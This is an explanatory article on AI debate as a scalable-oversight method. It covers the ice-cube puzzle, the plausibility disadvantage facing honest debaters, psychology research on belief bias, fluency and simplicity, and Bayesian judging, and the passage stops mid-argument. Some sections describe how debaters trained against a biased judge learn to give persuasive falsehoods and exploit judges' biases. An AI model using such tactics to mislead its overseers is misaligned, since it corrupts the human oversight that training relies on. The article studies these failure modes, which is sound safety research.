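# Counterintuitive truths in AI debate: when a plausible falsehood beats the correct answer

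## What an AI debate is and why a surprising truth can lose one

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that the people overseeing them cannot answer. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which one won. The verdict can serve as the answer to the question, but in the original design it is mainly the reward used to train the two systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

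AI debate is meant to help people judge answers whose flaws they might miss on their own. A common way to train an AI system is to have people rate what it does and reward whatever they rate highly. This works for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, because even people who couldn't program a backflip can recognise one. It stops working when an answer can contain a flaw that the rater misses. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of debate experiments with human players at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a strong incentive to be lazy and some incentive to give wrong answers. Debate adds a second physicist, paid only for beating the first, in the hope that they will point out what the layperson missed.

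### The game

Irving and colleagues set out the simplest version in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

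The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, so even if the judge feels sure, the debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

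The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. The debaters don't list all the beaches, February temperatures and air fares, and Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is decent evidence of which is better.

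All of this depends on the paper's central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because any lie gives the opponent something to refute. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

They do offer a mathematical analogy, in which the judge is replaced by a fast algorithm $H$ that outputs true or false. Alone, $H$ can only settle questions simple enough to compute directly, written $H(q)$. With one debater supplying a statement $x$, it can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, where $x$ is hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who may reply $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning there is a statement $x$ for which $H$ outputs true whatever the reply. Each further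 turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. So in principle a weak judge can supervise debaters far more capable than itself. But the proof relies on an $H$ that is chosen to suit the problem and is never wrong about the final position it sees, and we can't choose a human judge's intuitions in the same way.

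The "honest debater" is the side defending the correct answer, and the "dishonest debater" is the side defending an incorrect one, whatever either system believes. The game's design doesn't assign these roles, but experimenters often do. They reason that if the honest side can beat any dishonest opponent, honesty is the winning strategy and training should find it.

### An ice cube with a bubble in it

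An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Barnes and colleagues used this question in their experiments. It goes back to *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short, tricky problems that take careful thought but very little calculation. The team wanted questions that their debaters understood thoroughly but that smart, attentive judges would still often get wrong. In a podcast interview, Beth Barnes described an iceberg version of the puzzle as "deceptively tricky" (Filan, 2021).

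The water level stays the same. University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* explains the reason for plain ice, which goes back to Archimedes. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and melting does not change the ice's weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. A bubble adds volume to the cube but almost no weight. A cube containing 90 grams of ice and no bubble has a volume of about 98 cubic centimetres, with 90 below the surface and 8 above. A 20-cubic-centimetre bubble increases the volume to 118, but the weight is still 90 grams, so 90 cubic centimetres remain below the surface and 28 are now above. The bubble makes the cube float higher without pushing aside more water, so it leaves no gap for the water to fall into when it escapes.

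Epstein's explanation, as neorich retells it in the physics forum thread *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, uses no numbers. If the bubble slid to the top of the ice, the weight would stay the same, and so would the water level. If the bubble then popped, an ordinary piece of ice would remain, and floating ice doesn't change the water level when it melts.

The rival answer is that the level falls, because the bubble escapes. To many people this sounds better, and it is easy to see why. It is one short sentence with a cause and an effect in it. The bubble is real, it does take up room, and it does escape. Everyone has taken a bulky object out of a full sink and watched the water go down. The listener has to supply only one false step, that the room the bubble took up was room in the water, and most listeners will supply it without noticing. One reader who replied to GlobalSpec's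 *Water Volume* (2005), an engineering site's puzzle about ice cubes with marbles in them, reasoned in just this way: the trapped air leaves, an empty space remains, and the water sinks to fill it. (With marbles in the ice the level really does fall, but because of the marbles.)

Some true facts also seem to support the false answer. The level does fall if the ice contains a lump of iron. After following Epstein's explanation, neorich still argued that the level falls, because the air's weight displaces a little water and the air then escapes. This is a fair point about the physics, which is why the correct answer includes the proviso "neglecting the weight of the air". The air in the cube above weighs about 0.02 grams, so losing it would lower the water in an ordinary glass by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. A dishonest debater could use this objection effectively because it is true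 and sounds expert, and a judge with no feel for the quantities can't tell that it makes no visible difference.

### The plausibility disadvantage

A typical judge therefore leans towards the wrong answer before the debate begins. This puts the honest debater at a *plausibility disadvantage*, which is the gap between the judge's prior for the false answer and the lower prior for the correct one. A prior is the probability the judge gives an answer before hearing the debate. The honest debater can still win, but has to change the judge's mind, while the opponent only has to prevent that.

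The gap can arise because the correct answer contradicts the judge's intuition about how things work. Alaska beating Bali is a mild case and easy to correct, since a single remark about a passport relies only on what the judge already understands. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) raises the concern that people accept plausible but wrong arguments that fit their existing mental models. In its public health example, a judge who rightly believes that masks help against COVID-19 may still misjudge the narrower claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

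A correct answer can also be counterintuitive because the argument for it is long. A judge who tries the question alone will reach the answer that takes the fewest steps, which for the ice cube is that the water level falls. The longer argument is also at a disadvantage in the debate itself. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues had settled on by the end of 2019, a debater's claim and its two to four supporting claims had to fit into 250 characters in total. "It falls, because the bubble escapes and leaves a gap" takes about a fifth of that. The case for "stays the same" has to give the rule about floating objects, say that a bubble adds no weight and that the cube therefore floats higher, and then explain what happens when it melts. All of this can fit, but only in a form that a newcomer will struggle to understand.

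The correct answer may also depend on concepts that the judge lacks, in which case it can lose even if the judge has no contrary intuition. Someone who has never learned about displacement may have no view about floating bodies, but will still find "it displaces its own weight" less persuasive than a story about a bubble leaving a hole. Barnes and colleagues chose the physics puzzles partly because they involve concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, which debate will eventually have to handle.

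These sources are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. More time helps with a long explanation but may not help with a stubborn intuition, and a glossary helps with a missing concept. The problem about an ice cube in a glass of water is awkward because it combines all of them.

### How the original paper put the worry

From the start, one of the worries Irving and colleagues raised was that Bob might have no argument that would convince the judge if Alice opened with a false statement the judge already believed. They point to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it is valid.

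They also describe a problem specific to debate. A debate follows one path through the possible arguments, guided by the points on which the debaters disagree. One debater's case may therefore rest on a premise that the other accepts but the judge does not. Suppose the honest debater says that a floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water, however large it is. The dishonest debater knows this is true and doesn't dispute it. The judge thinks that a bigger cube must push aside more water, so the honest argument seems wrong at a step that nobody is discussing. The honest debater can use some of a limited word count to defend a point nobody has attacked, or move on and leave the judge unconvinced. Barnes and colleagues later told judges to assume that any claim both debaters accept is true. That rule is sensible, but a judge can follow it and still find the conclusion hard to believe.

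The 2018 paper interprets the PSPACE result as implying a threshold of judging ability above which debate is limited only by how capable the debaters are. It leaves open whether people are above that threshold and lists things to try if they are not: taking majority votes among several judges, giving more weight to judges who test well, changing the instructions, having judges practice, or finding out which questions people cannot judge with confidence. It adds that good debaters would themselves learn to influence the judge's belief bias, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts if it is harder.

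Irving and colleagues illustrate their worry about missing concepts with an example meant to make readers uneasy. Alice claims that a mathematical proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge knows hardly any of the words. The debaters must keep narrowing the dispute until what remains is an inference so simple that the judge can check its form without understanding its content. Later versions of the method, known as recursive debate, make this narrowing an explicit rule. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are any good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand. They expect little harm if a debate fails by ending in a justified admission that the question is too hard, but the result could be disastrous if one debater misleads the judge.

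Even with an unbiased judge, the truth might lose. Many sound conclusions combine several lines of evidence, while a debate focuses on one. Some need a method of reasoning, such as probability theory, that the debater would first have to persuade the judge to trust, and the authors concede that this might be impossible. OpenAI's shorter announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says more bluntly that people might be poor judges because they are not smart enough even after the dispute has narrowed, or because they will believe whatever they want to believe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell concluded that only experiments on people could settle such doubts.

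### What training does with a small bias

A judge's occasional mistakes, such as falling for the bubble story, are harder to tolerate in an AI debate than those of a court or exam board. The verdict in an AI debate is a training signal, and training pushes a system towards whatever wins.

For the ice cube question alone, suppose the judge picks the true answer, "stays the same", over "falls" with probability $p = 0.45$ when each side is argued as well as it can be. Suppose also that two debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. Against an opponent who tells the truth, a debater wins 50% of the time by agreeing and 55% by saying "falls". Against an opponent who says "falls", it wins 45% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by agreeing. The false answer wins more often in both cases, so if training runs to its limit, a judge who is wrong in 55 debates out of 100 will produce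 a system that gives the false answer every time.

The same arithmetic makes debate attractive when the judge leans toward the truth. With $p$ at 0.55, the truth wins out just as completely, and Barnes and colleagues rely on this when they argue that honest play is optimal as long as the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. In real training, one network learns from many questions at once and never reaches the limit. The damage a bias does then depends on whether the network can identify the questions that judges get wrong, and predicting the judge is a large part of winning debates. Barnes expected that a model trained to imitate human verdicts would supply much of the feedback in practice, but replacing the human judge with such a model doesn't help, because an accurate imitation will also prefer "falls".

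Irving and colleagues concede that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to reward, so the debaters could agree on consistent lies. Barnes told Filan that the gap between convincing people and giving a valid argument is "definitely a problem", though she thought better rules could address many of the objections that first come to mind.

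Neither debater is forced to lie, and both may defend the same answer. This is an advantage of debate according to the 2018 paper, but it becomes a weakness if the judge leans towards "falls" so strongly that even the best honest argument fails. Both debaters then learn to open with "falls", and no one argues against it. The debates are also a means of training the system. The paper says that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate, so a user who asks about the ice cube would be told that the level falls and never see an objection.

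## How people judge whether a claim is plausible

A judge who reads that the water level falls because the bubble escapes will often feel that this is right before checking it. Psychologists have measured several factors that contribute to this feeling: how easy the claim is to read, how familiar it is, whether it fits what the reader already believes, and how simple an explanation it offers. Their effects on people's judgements range from very small to large.

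### Claims that are easy to read

Processing fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a statement. Wänke and Hansen (2015) explain in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people's judgements depend on this feeling of ease as well as on what the statement says, and that a statement is more likely to seem true when it feels easy to read.

In a classic test, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, the students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the harder ones true only at chance level.

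This effect is small. The average scores for easy and hard text differed by about 0.13 standard deviations ($d \approx 0.13$), where the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for easy text would fall at about the 55th percentile of the scores for hard text.

Both sides of an AI debate normally appear in the same type, so colour won't favour either. Their wording can still differ, and Reber and Schwarz expected anything that makes a statement easier to process to have the same effect as an easy-to-read colour. If they were right, a sentence about a bubble leaving a gap would seem slightly more plausible than one about displacement.

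### Claims people have met before

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. In the usual experiment, people read a list of true and false statements, then later judge a mix of old and new ones. They call the old statements true more often, whether or not they are. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found an effect of $d = 0.49$, almost four times that of text colour. On the same bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 69% of new ones. Unkelbach, in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), argues that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because easy statements tend to be true.

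Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found this effect by including statements about things its participants knew. Researchers had assumed that repetition only works on people who don't know the answer, and that nobody who knew better would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice.

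They then compared two models of what happens in a reader's mind. Suppose a statement is false. Let $K$ be the probability that the reader retrieves the knowledge that refutes it, $F$ the probability that a feeling of ease settles the matter, and $G$ the probability that a reader with nothing else to go on guesses "true". If ease comes first, and people consult their knowledge only when ease hasn't already decided, the probability of answering "true" is

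$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G.$$

If knowledge comes first, it is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G].$$

The difference matters most when people know the subject well. Suppose, for illustration, that $K = 0.9$, $G = 0.5$, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of people who accept the falsehood then rises from 14.5% to 24% in the first model, and from 5.5% to 6% in the second.

The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model, which had more parameters than the data could determine. The knowledge-first model also assumed that recalling what refutes a false statement is as easy as recalling what confirms a true one. Once it allowed one to be easier than the other, both models fitted seven existing datasets about equally well. Two new experiments,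 with 324 people in total, supported the knowledge-first model.

Whether repetition can sway a judge who knows better is still in dispute. This matters less in AI debate, because the judge usually doesn't know the answer, and nobody disputes that repetition sways people who don't. A debate judge also differs from the usual study participant in trying from the start to work out what is true. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) give their finding in their title, *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*. The 0.49 figure is therefore probably too high for repetition within a debate. It may be closer for a misconception the judge has heard many times before and never questioned.

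### Conclusions people already believe

Belief bias, which Irving and colleagues feared would let a false opening statement win, is much larger. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true.

If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be. This argument is valid, but few people believe its conclusion. The same premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes. People know that this second conclusion is true, but the premises would also hold in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

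Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave problems like these to students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most students read the premises in a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper article. The researchers told them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who said that it followed.

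| Argument and conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The two middle rows matter most for AI debate because they match the case where an honest debater has a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion and the opponent has an invalid argument for a believable one. People accepted the invalid argument more often than the valid one in all three experiments, though by only four percentage points in the second.

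The students did respond to logic, but more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In those cases, they accepted valid arguments 38 to 49 points more often than invalid ones. When the conclusion was believable, the difference was about 20 points in the later experiments, and there was none in the first. A judge's acceptance of an argument for something that already sounds right is therefore weak evidence that the argument is good.

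Evans and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results. The long passages might have distracted people from the premises, but a group that saw only the premises showed the same pattern. In case the students had misunderstood the task, the researchers told them twice in the third experiment to say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. Two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A separate group rated the unbelievable conclusions only about one point below the middle of a seven-point believability scale, so even mild disbelief can considerably impair people's judgment of whether an argument is valid.

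Among students who thought aloud as they worked, those who reasoned from the premises to the conclusion showed the least bias. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, they followed their beliefs 30% of the time, compared with 70% for students who mentioned only the conclusion. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the figures were 54% and 73%. Only about a quarter of the spoken records showed reasoning that began with the premises. AI debate may make this approach even less common, because the judge sees each debater's answer before any argument for it.

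Psychologists disagree about why people check believable conclusions so little. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they don't believe it. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people don't fully understand what it means for a conclusion to follow from the premises, so they accept one that the premises allow but don't require. Evans and colleagues found little support for selective scrutiny in their recordings, since students were only slightly more likely to go back to the premises after an unbelievable conclusion.

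A debater could try to counter either problem by pointing to the step the judge skipped or describing a case where the premises hold but the conclusion fails. Some evidence also suggests that people notice when logic and belief conflict. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) tested 157 people, who were slower as well as less accurate on problems where the two conflicted.

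### Answers that come to mind first

A bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost \$1.10 and the two together \$1.20. If the ball costs $b$ dollars, the bat costs $b + 1$, so $2b + 1 = 1.10$ and $b = 0.05$.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) combined this problem with two similar ones into the Cognitive Reflection Test. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 comes to mind. The other asks when a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day will cover half a lake, if it covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is day 47, not day 24.

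Across 35 studies, Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. On average, they got 1.24 out of three questions right. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, only 48% got all three, while at the University of Toledo 5% did.

The wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem usually seems to come to mind first. People who gave the right answer had often written "10 cents" and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out the right answer and written "10 cents" instead. People do much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately, so they have to work it out.

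Frederick also asked people what percentage of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had answered "10 cents" guessed 92%, while those who had correctly answered "5 cents" guessed 62%, so the people who got it wrong thought the problem was easier. A debate judge who is wrong but finds the question easy has no reason to ask for another round of argument.

Researchers disagree about what the test measures. Frederick presented it as a measure of whether people stop to question their first answer. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* defends this reading and argues that, unlike intelligence tests, the test detects a tendency to settle for whatever takes the least mental effort. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*, point out that the questions also require arithmetic.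 In their two studies, numerical ability accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, and the tendency to reflect added nothing.

The dispute affects how to help a judge. A warning might be enough if people fail because they don't stop to think, but if they can't do the sum, someone has to do it for them. In AI debate the honest debater can do the sum, and Frederick chose problems whose solutions are easy to understand when explained. The ice cube problem is harder because the judge also has to accept a rule about floating objects.

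### Making people slow down

If people go wrong by trusting what comes easily, making a problem harder to read might make them think harder. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test when the questions appeared in a hard-to-read font. The idea became famous, and it would have given the designers of AI debates a simple remedy.

The finding that a hard-to-read font improves people's answers didn't hold up in later experiments. The original experiment had only 40 participants, as Collins recounts in *The study that just won't die*. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined it with 16 attempts to repeat it. On average, the 3,657 people who read the questions in an easy font got 1.43 out of three right, and the 3,710 who read them in a hard font got 1.42. The hard font slowed people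 down slightly. Meyer and colleagues also looked for groups or settings in which it might help, such as people with higher cognitive ability, and found none.

Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, extended the result to problems without mathematics. So slower reading doesn't by itself improve reasoning, and making a debate unpleasant to read would probably just tire the judge.

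### Explanations with fewer causes

People also prefer simple explanations. This is often reasonable, since one illness that causes all of someone's symptoms is usually more likely than two independent illnesses. An experiment can test whether people favour simplicity more than the probabilities justify only if it tells them the probabilities.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to explain an alien's symptoms using invented diseases. The alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the sore minttels, and a third causes only the spots. When people didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% thought the one disease that causes both symptoms was the most satisfying explanation.

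In the next experiment, 144 people also read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. The chance that an alien has the first disease is $50/750$, or about 7%. The chance that it has both of the others, if they are independent, is $(610/750) \times (620/750)$, or about 67%. The pair is about ten times as likely, but 39% of people preferred the single disease.

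Lombrozo estimated the size of this preference by treating the share of people who chose each explanation as a probability. It then follows Bayes' rule, with an extra factor for simplicity:

$$\text{odds of choosing the simple explanation} \approx 4 \times \frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}.$$

The factor of four has a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. When having two diseases was twice as likely as having one, the formula gives 67% of people choosing the simple explanation, which matches the actual result. When it was ten times as likely, the formula gives 29%, but 39% chose the simple explanation. If the estimate is right, the evidence has to favour the complicated explanation by about four to one before half of people accept it. This figure describes a group, and an individual might have a much stronger preference for simplicity or none.

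In a third experiment, people saw the aliens one screen at a time and got no totals. The preference was weaker, at roughly two to one, but it affected what people remembered. When the two diseases were twice as likely, people who had chosen the single disease thought 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen the pair thought 8% did. The true figure was about 7%. If the same thing happens in a debate, a judge who settles early on a simple answer may misremember the evidence in its favour.

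The preference for simple explanations depends on how causes and effects are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found it strongest in cases like Treda's, where one cause or two could explain two separate effects. It was modest when one cause or two could explain a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb. They take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it will fit the facts well.

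That leaves some room for an honest debater with a complicated answer who can point to facts that the simple answer doesn't explain. These experiments also measure simplicity by the number of causes, not the number of reasoning steps. The argument that the water level stays the same has more steps than its rival but doesn't need more causes, so the factor of four may not apply to it.

### Which effects could decide a debate

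Suppose the arguments in a debate are evenly matched, so a judge with no initial leaning would choose either side half the time. If the judge instead favored the simpler answer four to one, its chances would rise to 80%. To bring the judge back to even, an honest debater defending the other answer would need arguments that the judge finds four times as probable if that answer is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of four). Belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions seem believable, could matter just as much. It raised acceptance of valid arguments by 24 to 46 percentage points and of invalid ones by 53 to 84.

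Either effect is large enough to decide a close debate, and both are hard to remove because they depend on the answer being defended. Whoever defends "the level falls" has the advantage of a believable answer, however the organisers arrange the debate.

The shift of about five points from legibility could in principle matter, since training can magnify a small bias, but only if it favoured the false answer every time. Organisers can prevent this by printing both sides in the same type, and hard-to-read fonts can be ignored. Repetition has a medium-sized effect and could tip a close debate if only one side used it. With equal word limits, both sides can repeat themselves, and each repetition leaves less room for new arguments. The remaining advantage goes to false answers the judge had already heard many times elsewhere.

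Even the large effects may shrink when someone states the decisive point. In Lombrozo's last experiment, the two-disease explanation was one and a half times as likely as the single-disease one. Of the people who had to work this out for themselves, 61% chose the single disease, compared with 17% of those who were told how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Asking a different group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one helped much less, with 46% still choosing the single disease. The groups had only 18 to 24 people each, but the difference is large, and an honest debater can supply a missing comparison. The students in Plymouth received firmer instructions to be logical, but nobody showed them where a particular argument failed.

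## When a judge should trust a first impression and when a debater can exploit it

A judge who reasons perfectly can still rule against the truth if it seemed unlikely enough at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount of argument needed to overturn a first impression. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

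$$\text{odds after the debate} = \text{odds before the debate} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose the judge gives "the water level stays the same" a 10% chance and "it falls" a 90% chance, so the odds on the true answer are 1 to 9. The judge then finds the honest debater's arguments four times as probable if the level stays the same as if it falls. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%, so the judge still rules for the falsehood. A second round of equally strong arguments would bring the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, and the honest debater would win.

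The second round counts in full only if it gives the judge a new reason, independent of the first. Restating the first argument in better words has a likelihood ratio close to one and leaves the judge near 31%. A more doubtful judge also needs more rounds. A judge who starts at 1% needs a combined likelihood ratio above 99 to pass 50%, which takes four independent rounds of this strength.

The judge in this example makes no error in handling the evidence. Whether the ruling is reasonable depends on whether the 90% was.

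### Why a first impression deserves weight

A judge is calibrated if answers they are 90% sure of turn out right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 questions where they are 90% sure, a calibrated judge who goes with their first impression is right 900 times, which is hard to improve on. Suppose one round of debate favours the true answer in 80% of cases and the false one in 20%, which gives the likelihood ratio of four used above. The table shows how many of the 1,000 questions different judges get right.

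| What the judge relies on | Familiar answer true (900) | Surprising answer true (100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| One round of argument only | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| First impression and one round | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| First impression and two independent rounds | 864 | 64 | 928 |

A judge who goes by the arguments alone correctly rejects the first impression on 80 surprising truths but wrongly rejects it on 180 familiar ones. With two rounds, a judge who uses Bayes' rule rejects the first impression only when both rounds favor the other answer, and is right more often than a judge who relies on either the impression or the arguments alone.

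David Hume made the classical argument for this kind of caution in *Of Miracles* (1748). He wrote that people believe witnesses because experience has shown that testimony usually matches the facts. When a witness reports something the listener has seldom or never seen, the listener's experience of the world counts against their experience of witnesses, and only what is left over supports belief. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the story must exceed the odds against the event.

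Hume's own example shows that this policy can lead someone to reject a true claim. An Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly". Frost was unlike anything in the prince's experience, so he needed very strong testimony and had not yet received it. A judge who hears for the first time that an escaping bubble does not change the water level is in much the same position.

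Hume also said to be suspicious of witnesses who have a stake in what they claim. Both AI debaters have such a stake, because training rewards them for being believed.

### When an easy claim is likely to be true

Calibration can come from knowledge or from cruder cues. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask whether people are justified in believing a statement because it is easy to process. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs more often than chance. They concentrate on ease that comes from repetition, which is the best-supported kind. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition as very robust, but the results for visual contrast as mixed.

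Bayes' rule gives the probability that an easy statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy}) = \frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}.$$

If repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, the terms for ease cancel, and the probability that an easy statement is true is just $P(\text{true})$, the share of statements the person has encountered that are true. So ease works as a cue for truth as long as people encounter more truths than falsehoods.

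Reber and Unkelbach consider 100 repeated statements, of which 90 are true. In an earlier experiment, 71 students accepted about 60% of repeated statements, so they assume that people accept 60% of both the true and the false ones. That gives 54 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections, for an accuracy of 58%. Someone who accepted every repeated statement would reach 90%. If only half the statements were true, accuracy would be 50% however often people accepted them.

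They have no direct measurement of how many of the statements people encounter are true, but they give reasons to expect that most are. People usually say what they believe. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also fit together, which makes them easier to process.

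The argument depends heavily on which statements are counted. One of the paper's reviewers counted every possible statement, not just those a person has met. If one statement in a thousand is true, and a third of true statements and a thousandth of false ones feel easy, then an easy statement has only a one in four chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that only the statements people have met matter to them. That reply is fair for everyday life, but a debate judge meets a very unusual sample. When the two sides defend incompatible answers, at least one answer is false, and both come from systems trained to make them sound right.

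People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to take in when they are in a particular setting. Reber and Unkelbach point out that experienced readers of murder mysteries know the obvious solution is never the right one. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, people practised on a set of statements in which all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones, and they also became suspicious of repeated statements. Practice debates with known answers might teach judges something similar, provided the obvious answer is wrong as often in those debates as in real ones.

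### Which questions reach the judge

The calibrated judge is right on 900 questions and wrong on 100. Suppose the debaters know the correct answers and can predict the judge's leaning. On the 900, the familiar answer is both true and popular, so a debater who wants to win has no reason to depart from it. On the other 100, the familiar answer is false but still popular, so a debater may well defend it. If the opponent is always honest, the two sides agree on the 900 and dispute only the 100. The judge therefore starts every debate leaning toward the wrong answer, despite being as well calibrated as before over all 1,000 questions.

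Organisers can create the same problem by choosing hard questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built debates around little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Before the debate, the human judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. After it, they were right 57.6% of the time. Judges who began less confident improved more, and those who were highly confident at the end were more reliable, so confidence was still somewhat informative even on these questions.

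A judge could try to correct for selection by treating a dispute between strong debaters as a sign that the familiar answer is wrong. This works only while debaters don't dispute familiar truths, and they have a reason to do so once judges start to lean towards the surprising side of every dispute. A dispute then no longer indicates which answer is right. Debaters who can steer a debate towards particular sub-questions can also look for the ones on which judges tend to err.

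### Arguments chosen because they persuade

Debaters also choose the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), imagine a prosecutor and a judge who agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor must by law report every result truthfully, but decides what to investigate.

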